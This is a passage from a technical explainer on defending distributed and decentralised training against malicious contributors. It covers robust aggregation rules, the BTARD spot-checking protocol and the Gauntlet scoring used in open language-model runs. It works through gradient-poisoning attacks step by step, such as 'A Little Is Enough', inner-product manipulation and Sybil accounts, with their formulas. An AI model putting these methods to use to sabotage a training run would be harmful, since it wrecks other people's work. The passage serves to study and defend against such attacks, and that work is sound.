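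With five attackers among 20, Bareilles and colleagues bound Krum's coefficient between 1.5 and 8.7, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 15, between 2.0 and 5.8. The ranges overlap, so we can't yet tell from worst-case theory which rule is better in this case. Both coefficients are well above the floor of 0.5.

Organisers also have to tell most of these rules how many attackers to expect. If they guess too low, the guarantee no longer holds. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that guessing too high weakens it. Under the paper's formula, a rule configured for eight attackers among 20 contributors has a coefficient of at least 0.8 when only two are present, more than six times the minimum for a rule configured for two. The median doesn't need this guess, which may be one reason it has lasted. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*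 (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) still extends the median and the trimmed mean to new statistical problems, with the attackers' share below one half.

Later rules do not remove the error either, including centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the result. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that some of it remains even with infinitely many contributors. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by giving contributors overlapping work. Each one computes gradients on several portions of the data and sends their average, which makes honest updates more alike and false ones easier to distinguish. If everyone processed all the data, the honest updates would be identical, but sharing the run would save no work. The method still needs more than half of the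 contributors to be honest.

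## Small false gradients that robust rules let through

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all keep false updates from straying far from the honest ones, but they can't require a perfect match because honest gradients also differ from one another. An attacker can use this room for error to push in the same direction round after round. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that errors of this size could badly damage image classifiers under every robust rule tested.

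### Hiding in the noise

The attackers agree on one false update. For each parameter they estimate the mean μ of the honest values and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread. Then they all send

μ + zσ

If z is too large, the rule treats the false values as outliers. The attackers therefore want the largest z at which their shared value is still likely to be the median. This requires a few honest values to lie even further out, so that together with the false ones they make up a majority.

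Suppose 24 of 50 contributors collude. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two of the 26 honest values to lie above their own and the other 24 to lie below. If the honest values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), z is the point with 24/26, or 92.3 percent, of the curve below it, about 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 50 values are then 24 honest, 24 false and two honest, so the median is false.

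With n contributors, m attackers and s honest values needed for a majority, the condition is

Φ(z) = (n − m − s) / (n − m)

where Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. A reviewer of the conference version writes it this way on NeurIPS's page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019). The first version of the paper divided by all 50 contributors, which gives 48/50 and a z of 1.75. That is a little too bold, since on average only one of the 26 honest values lies beyond 1.75.

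The attackers don't need to see anyone else's update. They can train honestly on a few of their own machines and measure the mean and spread of the resulting updates, though this takes some real computation. Another reviewer complained that the paper never says whether the attackers in its tests used only their own data.

### More parameters, more room

A year earlier, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, had found a different weakness in rules like Krum, which compare whole updates by distance. If two honest updates differ by a small amount e in each of d parameters, the distance between them is e√d. An attacker can copy the honest average in every parameter but one, and put an error of about e√d in that one. By distance alone, this update looks no worse than an honest one. In a model with a million parameters, that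 error can be about 1,000 times e, and it can be larger in bigger models.

In a test on MNIST, 27 of 57 contributors sent small false gradients for the first 50 rounds and then stopped. Under Krum, the model was still useless 950 rounds later. The attack had pushed it into a region that ordinary training could not get it out of in that time, although going back to a saved checkpoint would have worked. With nine attackers among 39 contributors, Krum still failed at a high learning rate. At a fifth of that rate it withstood the attack, but training was very slow.

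Checking each parameter separately makes it easy to spot an entry 1,000 times too large. El Mhamdi and colleagues' rule, Bulyan, checks both whole updates and individual parameters. It runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, where n is the number of contributors and f is the largest number of attackers the rule allows for. Then, for each parameter, it averages the selected values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors. In their tests, nine attackers out of 39 did it no visible harm.

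Baruch and colleagues' attack gets past Bulyan because it spreads the error evenly, so no single parameter stands out. The attack is also hard to detect by distance. If the noise in different parameters is independent, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest updates and about (1 + z²)dσ² between a false update and an honest one, so the two are equal at z = 1. The colluders' updates are also identical, so the distance between any two of them is zero, which gives them better Krum scores than the honest contributors.

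Three colluders among 51 participants are enough for this. Krum then scores each update by adding up 46 distances. An honest update scores about 92dσ² and a false one about 88dσ², so Krum picks the false one.

### What the attack did to each rule

The main tests had 51 contributors and used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the contributors were attackers and z was 1. Without an attack, the network classified 59.6 percent of the test images correctly. Baruch and colleagues give the losses in accuracy as percentages of that figure, and the last column converts them.

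| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Guessing at random would give 10 percent. When only 5 percent of the contributors were attackers, Krum still lost a third of its accuracy.

Plain averaging did best because the honest majority dilutes a small error. On MNIST, where 12 of the 51 contributors attacked with z = 1.5, the average moved by only about 0.36σ. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean there, probably because its selection step can concentrate the attackers. If all 12 of their updates get through, they make up 12 of the 27 selected. Organisers can't just go back to averaging, though. Baruch and colleagues point out that one attacker could send a huge update in case the run uses averaging, while the rest send small ones.

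By the conference formula, 12 attackers among 51 can expect to capture the median only with a z of about 0.36. The tests used much larger shifts and still did damage, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on capturing the median exactly. According to the abstract of the published *A Little Is Enough*, fewer than 25 percent of contributors, working together, cut accuracy by half on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

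How much damage attackers can do with a small shift depends on the task. Baruch and colleagues shifted every contributor's values by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place. Accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.0 percent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10. They say the drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because honest contributors disagree more on harder tasks. A language model might be more exposed still, but they didn't test one.

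They call preventing convergence "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing and the operator will notice. The operator could then leave out one group of contributors at a time and see whether training improves, which is sensible if the attackers can't come back under new names. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that a company would gain from spoiling a competitor's training run.

### Turning the step uphill

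*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) reaches a similar result by considering the direction of the step. Training lowers the loss only if the combined update points broadly the same way as the true gradient, which means their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) must be positive. Many robust rules guarantee only that the combined update lies within some distance of the true gradient. Once the true gradient is shorter than that distance, the combined update can point the opposite way.

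In their example for the median, the three honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

An attacker needs a subtler false gradient to get past Krum, which scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. Suppose six honest contributors send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker scores 0.0244, which comes entirely from the distances to 0 and 0.02, and the best honest score is 0.0304. Krum therefore picks −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

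In the full attack, every attacker sends the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by −ε. Xie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors. Against the median, 12 attackers succeeded with ε = 10 and with ε = 0.1, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Against Krum, 11 attackers succeeded with ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but failed with ε = 10. This explains why Krum withstood reversed gradients in the tests by Blanchard and colleagues, where the attackers had scaled the gradients up.

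The attackers' shares in these experiments, 44 and 48 percent, are close to the limit of one half, so the results are weak evidence about a run with a few saboteurs. The proof for the median also assumes the largest possible minority of attackers. With 13 honest contributors, it applies once the true gradient is below about 0.29σ in every parameter, which tends to happen late in training.

Both attacks shift the mean of the honest gradients. *A Little Is Enough* adds a multiple of the standard deviation, and *Fall of Empires* subtracts a multiple of the mean itself. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks in this form and uses them as its two standard tests.

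### Keeping track of who sent what

Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proposed a defence against both attacks in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean use no information from earlier rounds. In a single round, a contributor whose value is one standard deviation too high looks just like an honest contributor with an unlucky batch. Over 100 rounds, the honest errors mostly cancel while the attacker's add up, but a rule can detect this only if it keeps a record of who sent which update.

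They proved that this weakness is unavoidable for rules without memory. For any such rule, and with enough contributors, there is a simple bowl-shaped loss on which the error stays at or above the order of

δσ² / c

Here δ is the attacker's share and c is the curvature of the bowl. More rounds of training don't remove this error, and it grows without limit as the bowl gets flatter. The theorem proves only that every rule fails on at least one problem.

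Their remedy starts with momentum. Each contributor keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that:

new average = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old average

If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, β = 0.9 reduces the noise to about 23 percent of its original size, and β = 0.99 reduces it to 7 percent. A constant bias doesn't shrink, so with β = 0.9 an attacker who kept sending μ + σ would be more than four of the new standard deviations from the mean. To stay hidden, they would have to cut the false shift to less than a quarter of its original size.

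The organisers then combine the running averages by centred clipping. They start from the previous round's result, v, and calculate

new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

where mᵢ is contributor i's running average and ‖mᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v. Anything within the radius τ counts in full, and the formula shortens anything further away to length τ. One attacker can therefore contribute a shift of at most τ/n. Take the earlier example, in which a false value of −14 dragged the average of four honest values near 1 down to −2, and set v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5. The honest differences cancel, the false difference of −15 becomes −0.5, and the new v is 0.9.

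For attackers' shares up to 10 percent, the guarantee after l passes of clipping is

expected squared error ≤ 3 × (9.7δ)ˡ × (squared error of the starting v) + 4000δρ²

where ρ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At a share of 5 percent, the first term roughly halves with every pass, but the second is 200ρ², which is far too loose to reassure an organiser. Karimireddy and colleagues say they made no attempt to find the best constants. Gaucher and colleagues have since given a much tighter bound for a version of the rule. With two attackers among 20, its robustness coefficient is at most 0.29, compared with 1.31 for their bound on the trimmed mean and a minimum of 0.125 for any rule.

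The result for a whole training run is more encouraging. With momentum and any rule that meets their definition of robustness, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls roughly in line with

√(σ² × (1/n + δ) / T)

This goes to zero as T grows, so the attackers can delay training but not stop it. One attacker among 20 contributors doubles the sum in the inner brackets, so by this formula the run needs twice as many rounds. With ten attackers among 100 contributors, it needs 11 times as many, which might make the organisers run out of money.

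In experiments, 25 contributors trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. Five of them were attackers, or 11 for the inner-product attack. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Adding momentum generally helped all of them. Centred clipping with momentum was the best in almost every test, and against both of the subtle attacks its accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers.

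The theory also assumes that the same contributors are dishonest throughout. If different contributors can be dishonest each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some identification, which suits a whitelisted run. A permissionless run could give newcomers little weight until they had built up a history, though a patient attacker could also do this.

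Krum and the median are also a poor choice for training language models, because they favour typical updates and ignore rare ones, even when the rare ones are honest and important. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this without any attackers, on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next and so on. Rules based on medians reached only 75 percent accuracy because they learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75 percent of the images. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way. Language data is often similarly uneven, with many rare words and topics.

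### When contributors hold different data

Momentum works because it averages out noise over many rounds, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between contributors. A contributor who trains only on French legal texts will send unusual updates in every round, and nobody can tell from the updates alone whether the cause is unusual data or sabotage. Keeping records for longer doesn't stop attackers from hiding among such differences.

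This puts a floor under the error. By a bound that Gaucher and colleagues cite, for any training method there are problems on which the finished model's squared gradient is at least

(G² / 4) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

A fully trained model would have a gradient of zero. G measures how much the honest contributors' gradients still differ when their average is zero, while B, as before, measures disagreement relative to the size of that average. With B = 0 and 20 contributors, the remaining gradient has a length of at least 0.18G if two are attackers and at least 0.35G if five are. Better aggregation rules can bring the remaining gradient closer to this minimum but not below it.

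Handing out text at random from one pool makes both G and B zero, and also raises the share of attackers a run can tolerate. Runs on shared public text can therefore avoid most, though perhaps not all, of the floor. It is safer to hand out fresh portions every round, because small differences between portions persist if each contributor keeps the same one for the whole run. The organisers also need a way to check that contributors use the text they receive, because even an honest contributor who trains on other text brings the differences back.

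### Proofs closer to language-model training

Most of the older theorems assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters change. In neural networks, it often changes faster where the gradient itself is large. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, proved a guarantee that allows for this. Contributors send their running averages, the organisers combine them with a robust rule, and then they rescale the result to a fixed length before taking the step. An attacker can still influence the direction of a step but not its size. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient so far is at most of the order of

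1/K^(1/4) + 4κζ

where κ is a robustness coefficient (here for plain instead of squared distances) and ζ measures how much the contributors' data differ. The second term is the floor again, and it is zero when everyone shares the same data. The first falls slowly: halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

They also trained a tiny language model, with about 400,000 parameters, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Three of the 20 contributors were attackers, and each contributor held its own stretch of text. Perplexity, roughly the effective number of candidates for the next character, started above 60. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* with z = 1, it fell to between 10.6 and 10.7. The attack didn't derail the model, but its harm is hard to judge because the results include no run without attackers.

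*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, November 2026) extended the theory to Muon, a recent method for turning gradients into parameter changes that has done well on large language models. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the step so that no direction within the matrix dominates. The guarantee again has a floor when participants' data differ. Muon only approximates the evening-out, and the guarantee allows for some error in it. But Malinovsky and colleagues note that using five approximation steps, as they did in their experiments, doesn't by itself show that the error is small enough.

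Their largest language model had 38 million parameters, making it about 1,900 times smaller than Covenant-72B, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Across four attacks, Muon with robust aggregation reached lower perplexity than the two versions of ordinary gradient descent they tried. The proofs for both methods also assume that contributors report after every gradient, while Covenant-72B's contributors took 30 local steps between reports.

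*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers training in which contributors take several local steps before sending an update, and relaxes the usual limit on the attackers' share. A central server computes its own update from a small set of data it has checked, then pulls each contributor's update towards that direction. The contributors have to trust whoever runs the server and chooses the data.

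## A protocol that rechecks random contributors: BTARD

A robust aggregation rule limits what attackers can do in one round, but it doesn't remove them from the run, and somebody has to operate it. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) proposes Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), a protocol that bans attackers and needs no trusted operator. Contributors combine their gradients by centred clipping, which limits the harm a false gradient does in one step. After every step they also recompute a few gradients chosen at random, which limits how many false ones an attacker can send before the others ban them.

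### Sharing out the server's job

BTARD builds on Butterfly All-Reduce, a way for machines to average their gradients without a server. Each of the n contributors cuts their gradient into n slices. One contributor collects everyone's first slice, averages them and sends the result to the group. Another does the same with the second slices, and so on. Each contributor sends and receives about two gradients' worth of data, however many people take part, whereas a central server would receive n gradients.

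This arrangement also lets attackers falsify the slice they aggregate for everyone else, not just the gradient they send.

### One step of the protocol

A step runs as follows.

1. Each contributor computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. Anyone with the dataset can repeat the calculation.
2. Before sending the gradient, each contributor broadcasts a hash of every slice. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Nobody can practically find different data with the same fingerprint, so contributors can't alter a gradient later without the others noticing.
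3. Contributors send their slices to the aggregators, who check them against the hashes and combine them by centred clipping. Each aggregator broadcasts a hash of the result, then sends the result itself.
4. The group draws a random number together.
5. The number selects m validators and m contributors for them to check, one each. A validator recomputes the other contributor's gradient instead of computing a new one for the next step.
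6. If the hashes don't match, the validator accuses the contributor. Everyone then recomputes the gradient and bans the contributor if it was false, or the validator if it was correct.

Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi for the last rule, since its first law punishes false accusers.

Contributors have to make the draw jointly, because an attacker who controlled it could make sure nobody checked their accomplices. Each contributor picks a secret string of random bits and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes are in, everyone reveals their string, and the group combines the strings bit by bit so that a single honest string makes the outcome unpredictable. Whoever reveals last learns the outcome early and could refuse to reveal, hoping for a better draw, so the others ban anyone who refuses and start again. Since the draw comes after the hashes, attackers must decide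 whether to cheat before they know whether anyone will check.

Attackers who become validators can approve each other's false gradients at no risk. They just can't arrange to be paired up.

Some misconduct has only one witness, who can't prove it to the rest, as when a contributor sends nothing to one aggregator. BTARD therefore lets any contributor remove any other without proof, but the one who does so must leave too. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that attackers in the minority can only reduce their own share this way. For example, if seven of 16 contributors are attackers (43.8 percent) and one of them removes an honest contributor, six of the remaining 14 are attackers (42.9 percent).

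That reasoning works against an attacker who wants to stay in the run and corrupt it, but it is less reassuring against one who only wants to stop the run. All seven attackers could leave, each removing one honest contributor. That would leave two honest contributors with an eighth of the original computing power.

### Catching a dishonest aggregator

Centred clipping repeats its calculation until the result x stops changing. At that point the clipped differences between the contributors' slices and the result add up to zero:

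Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is contributor i's slice and τ is the clipping radius. With τ = 0.5, the correct result for the earlier example of four honest values (1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0) and one false value (−14) is 0.875. The honest differences are 0.125, 0.225, 0.025 and 0.125, which sum to 0.5, and clipping shortens the false difference to −0.5, so the total is zero. If the aggregator reported 0.5 instead, the clipped differences would sum to 1.4, and anyone who saw them would know that the result was wrong.

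In a real run, each difference may have millions of entries, and sending them all to everyone would use more bandwidth than the slicing saved. So the group uses the random number to pick a random direction z, and each contributor broadcasts one number, the inner product of z with their clipped difference. If the differences add up to zero, these numbers do too. An error makes their sum nonzero unless z is exactly perpendicular to it, which has probability zero. The aggregator has to commit to a result before the draw, because someone who knew in advance that z would be (1, 1) could add an error of (0.3, −0.3) and pass.

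An accomplice could still broadcast a false number that brings the total back to zero. But a validator who recomputes the accomplice's gradient can also recompute this number, and the others then ban both the accomplice and the aggregator. The protocol also limits how far a colluding aggregator can shift the result. If more than half the contributors report that the result is too far from their own slice, everyone repeats the aggregation. This takes a lot of extra work, but according to Gorbunov and colleagues, it would happen only about once in every n steps in a large run where all contributors are honest.

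The tests add little traffic. Each contributor broadcasts about n hashes and n inner products and receives everyone else's, so the total per contributor is of the order of

d + n²

where d is the number of parameters. With 100 contributors, n² is 10,000, which is nothing next to the 72 billion parameters of Covenant-72B. The two terms become equal only at about 268,000 contributors. Waiting for messages could be a bigger problem on home connections, so the protocol groups them so that contributors wait for one another only twice per step, once in the background.

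### The odds of getting caught

Let q be the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker after a given step. The attacker survives k bad steps with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ

With n contributors, including b attackers, and m validators, q is (m/n) × (n − b)/(n − 1). The first factor is the chance of the attacker being selected for checking, and the second is the chance that the validator is honest. For seven attackers among 16 contributors, q is 3.75 percent with one validator and 7.5 percent with two.

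| Bad steps | Chance of survival, one validator | Chance of survival, two validators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 46% |
| 20 | 47% | 21% |
| 50 | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.04% |

On average, an attacker gets through about 27 bad steps with one validator and 13 with two. These figures are slight overestimates, because q rises as the group bans attackers, which leaves fewer contributors to check and makes a larger share of the validators honest. Spacing out the bad steps doesn't let an attacker get through more of them. Someone who cheats at every tenth step lasts about ten times as long, but the model has nine steps to recover after each false gradient.

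Random spot-checks predate decentralised training. Sarmenta developed them for volunteer computing projects like SETI@home in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. In that scheme, the organisers discard everything a saboteur has submitted, which they can do because the pieces of work are independent. In training, every step after a false gradient builds on parameters that the gradient helped produce, so the group can't remove its effect without going back to a checkpoint. BTARD leaves the damage in and relies on further training to repair it.

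The damage therefore has to be small, and centred clipping keeps it small. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that b attackers can shift a slice by at most τ × b/n. That is right for a single pass of clipping, but when the aggregator repeats the passes until the result settles, the attackers can shift the slice further, as in the example above, where one of five moved the result from 1.0 to 0.875. If clipping doesn't change the honest slices, the limit is τ × b/(n − b), however large the false gradients are. For seven attackers among 16, that is about 0.78τ.

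### What the proofs cover

Gorbunov and colleagues prove that attackers can delay training only by a limited amount. If the goal is a gradient of size ε, the steps needed include a term for ordinary noise and a term for attacks:

ordinary noise: σ² / (nε⁴)

attacks: nδσ² / (mε²)

where σ² measures the noise in the gradients and δ is the attackers' share. (Both leave out constants.) Halving ε multiplies the noise term by 16 and the attack term by only four, so the more accurate the model has to be, the less the attacks matter. This is a real improvement on centred clipping with momentum, where both terms grow by the same factor. Bans make the difference, because the attackers run out of bad steps.

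The formula for attacks assumes that everyone knows how many attackers are active at each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, the attack term is n times larger, and the proof uses plain averaging without clipping and relies on the checks. Both versions also assume that attackers make up at most about a tenth of the contributors.

The theory applies even less well to language models, because the noise in their gradients includes occasional very large values, which break one of its assumptions. Gorbunov and colleagues have a separate proof for such noise, but it covers only bowl-shaped losses. The case for BTARD in a language-model run with many attackers therefore depends on experiments.

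### Image classification with seven attackers out of 16

In the main experiment, 16 contributors trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 25,000 steps. With plain averaging and no attack, this set-up reaches 93.5 percent accuracy. Seven contributors behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. When one of these seven was randomly chosen as a validator, it accused nobody.

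| Attack | What the attackers sent |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Their own gradient, reversed and multiplied by 1,000 |
| Random direction | A large vector in one shared random direction, multiplied by 1,000 |
| Label flipping | A gradient computed on wrong labels |
| Delayed gradient | Their own gradient from 1,000 steps earlier |
| Inner-product manipulation | The honest average multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6 |
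| *A Little Is Enough* | A shared shift within the honest spread |

Gorbunov and colleagues tried a weak clipping radius of 10, which almost never affected honest gradients, and a strong one of 1, which clipped almost half of them. When nobody attacked, final accuracy with weak clipping was 0.1 percent better than with plain averaging, and with strong clipping it was 0.6 percent worse.

In the attacked runs, the group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. This fits the survival formula, which gives about a 2 percent chance that any of the seven would last longer against a single validator. Strong clipping with one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. With two validators, which use an eighth of the group's computing power, accuracy quickly returned to its level before the attack in every case.

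The clipping radius affects which kind of attack does more damage. Weak clipping (a large radius) behaves much like an average, so it is most vulnerable to huge gradients. Strong clipping (a small radius) behaves more like a median, which the attack in *A Little Is Enough* was designed to fool.

Starting the attack at step 10,000, closer to the end of training, changed little. One validator was enough at either radius when the attackers struck only every tenth step, or when there were three of them instead of seven.

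The same test included centred clipping on a trusted server, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). They failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise median didn't converge even without an attack. The comparison slightly favours BTARD, because these aggregation rules can't ban attackers and had to withstand them until training ended. But it also shows how much of BTARD's success comes from the bans.

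### Pretraining a language model

The other experiment used ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters. Sixteen machines trained it on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 to fill in missing words and judge whether two passages were in the right order. Each run took two to three days. Seven of the machines were again malicious and began attacking at step 1,000 or step 5,000, with a single validator in place.

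Without attacks, BTARD's loss was at most 1.3 percent higher than with plain averaging. Some attacks raised the loss a lot, but the model recovered much faster than it could have reached the same loss by training from scratch. Strong clipping sped up the recovery. Clipping on an ordinary processor added less than 3 percent to the time for each training step, and less than 4 percent during an attack.

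Gorbunov and colleagues then repeated the two most damaging attacks with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators. They ran each attack once.

| | Random direction | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | step 1,000 | step 5,000 |
| Effect on the loss | longer but milder | peaks after about 20 steps |
| All 31 attackers banned | within 100 to 150 steps | within 100 to 150 steps |
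| Loss back to its normal course | after about 150 steps | after about 150 steps |

These are good results for a run in which 48 percent of the contributors were attackers. Their main gap is that the language-model tests left out inner-product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that the attackers would need an extra round of averaging at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines. A well-funded attacker might still manage it, and *A Little Is Enough* can also work from estimates made on the attackers' own hardware. This was the attack that needed a second validator on CIFAR-10, so an organiser would most want to see it tested on a language model.

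### Making newcomers work first

Bans achieve little if an attacker can return immediately under a new name. Suppose a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, the organisers check a tenth of the work, and each worker has 50 pieces to do. By Sarmenta's formulas, if bans are permanent, at most about 1.8 percent of the accepted results are wrong. If saboteurs can leave after ten pieces and rejoin, the limit rises to 20 percent, which is no better than having no checks.

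The main BTARD protocol avoids the problem by fixing the list of contributors at the start, so the list can only shrink. For open runs, Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period. A newcomer computes a gradient at every step and publishes a signed hash of it, but the group leaves the gradient out of the average. Newcomers also can't aggregate slices or act as validators. They become full members once randomly chosen validators have approved T of their gradients, but a single missing or false gradient gets them banned. Full members must keep publishing hashes on the same terms.

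Probation takes T/q steps on average, with q roughly as before. In a run with 100 contributors, ten attackers and five validators, q is about 4.5 percent, so collecting 20 approvals takes about 440 steps. The organisers should set T high enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before the same attacker can return. In the experiments with seven attackers out of 16, a probation lasting a tenth of the run would have been more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. To avoid overloading the validators, the group also allows at most one person on probation for every two full members.

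The point of all this is to tie influence to computing power. Suppose an attacker has one machine and splits its time between two accounts, doing honest work for one with probability p and for the other with probability 1 − p. The expected number of accounts that pass is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

If the machine works for only one account, the sum is 1. If it divides its time equally and T is 10, the sum is about 0.002, and the chance that both accounts pass is about one in a million.

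Probation doesn't stop an attacker who owns many machines. *The Sybil Attack* proves that without a central authority to vouch for identities, someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pose as ρ participants. The paper also shows that if a group tests newcomers one after another, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities by reusing the same machine for each test. BTARD avoids this second problem because its test never ends. Constant testing would normally take up all of a computer's time, but BTARD uses the training work itself as the test.

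Probation doesn't keep a banned attacker out for good either. Getting in takes about T/q steps of honest work, and getting banned again takes about 1/q bad steps, so a returning attacker can attack on roughly one step in T + 1, or just under 5 percent of steps when T = 20. Attackers could also wait until all their accounts were full members and then attack at the same time. The cost to them would depend on the price of the honest work.

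Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it. It assumes that:

- nobody can compute a gradient by a shortcut or copy it from someone else;
- the messaging network itself withstands Sybil attacks;
- the digital signatures and hashes are secure;
- the attackers own less than half of the computing power, by a small margin. They need the margin because attackers can skip the work of validating each other and use the time to support extra accounts.

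A different defence is to penalise accounts that behave too much alike. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, designed one in which contributors give less weight to updates with similar histories. They found that attackers did better with fewer fake accounts. But they studied only targeted attacks, such as backdoors, in networks where everyone trains on private data. When all contributors draw on one public dataset, honest updates are also alike, and an attacker who only wants to derail the run can make each false update look different.

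### What BTARD needs from a run

BTARD requires an honest majority throughout the run. If attackers gained a majority even briefly, they could use the mutual removals to eliminate every honest contributor and still have accounts left. BTARD also requires public data, since validators can't recompute a gradient from text they don't have.

The gradients also have to be exactly reproducible. A difference in the last digit gives a completely different hash, so an honest contributor whose hardware rounds differently would appear to be cheating. The language-model experiment avoided this risk by using the same type of graphics chip in all 16 machines, but contributors to an open run may have different chips.

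Finally, every contributor must hold the whole model to compute gradients and to check other people's. BTARD therefore doesn't suit runs that split the model by layers, and it has no test for false activations, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider as threatening as false gradients.

Three of BTARD's four designers also helped organise an open training run. In *Training Transformers Together*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022) trained a model that draws pictures from text descriptions, with help from 37 volunteers over two and a half months. They advised organisers to authenticate participants, use robust aggregation such as BTARD, or both. Volunteers in their own run joined through an organisation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which let the team authenticate each one.

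## Two open runs on a public blockchain: Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

BTARD checks a gradient by recomputing it, which works only if honest contributors all get exactly the same answer. Gauntlet, the checking system behind Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, instead measures whether an update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet and its first run in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. The run, Templar-1B, produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and they believe it was the first truly permissionless pretraining run for a language model.

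Both runs used Bittensor, a public blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) that pays contributors in its own tokens. Bittensor hosts separate projects called subnets, and both runs took place on Subnet 3. Better work earned more tokens, so contributors had a reason to process extra text or tune their settings. A validator that recomputed the prescribed work would have rejected contributors who did this.

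### How Gauntlet scores a contributor

In each round, contributors upload their pseudo-gradients to cloud storage within a short time window. The validator picks a few at random and calculates for each one

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the shared model, Δ the pseudo-gradient, D a random sample of training text and L the loss. A positive score means the update lowered the loss on D. In the earlier model with one parameter and a loss of (*w* − 3)², the loss at *w* = 5 is 4. With β = 0.05, the correct gradient of 4 takes *w* to 4.8 and the loss to 3.24, and scores 0.76. The false gradient of −4 takes *w* to 5.2 and scores −0.84. The validator can tell the two gradients apart without knowing which is correct in advance, and it only has to run the model forwards on a little text.

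The step β is smaller than the run's learning rate because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. A step at the full learning rate would often raise the loss even when the contributor was honest.

Scores also vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor who does the same thing every time. Gauntlet therefore uses only the ranking within each round and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which produces a running LossRating for each contributor.

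A free-rider could still copy someone else's pseudo-gradient, since all of them are public, or register twice and send the same one under both names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor their own text in every round and compares how much the update helps on that text and on random text:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Contributors who trained on their assigned text usually gain more on it than on other text, so their μ becomes positive. With γ = 0.9, for example, ten passes in a row take μ from 0 to 0.65. A copier passes only about half the time, which keeps μ near zero. The test also makes a Sybil attack harder, because one machine has to train on separate text for every account.

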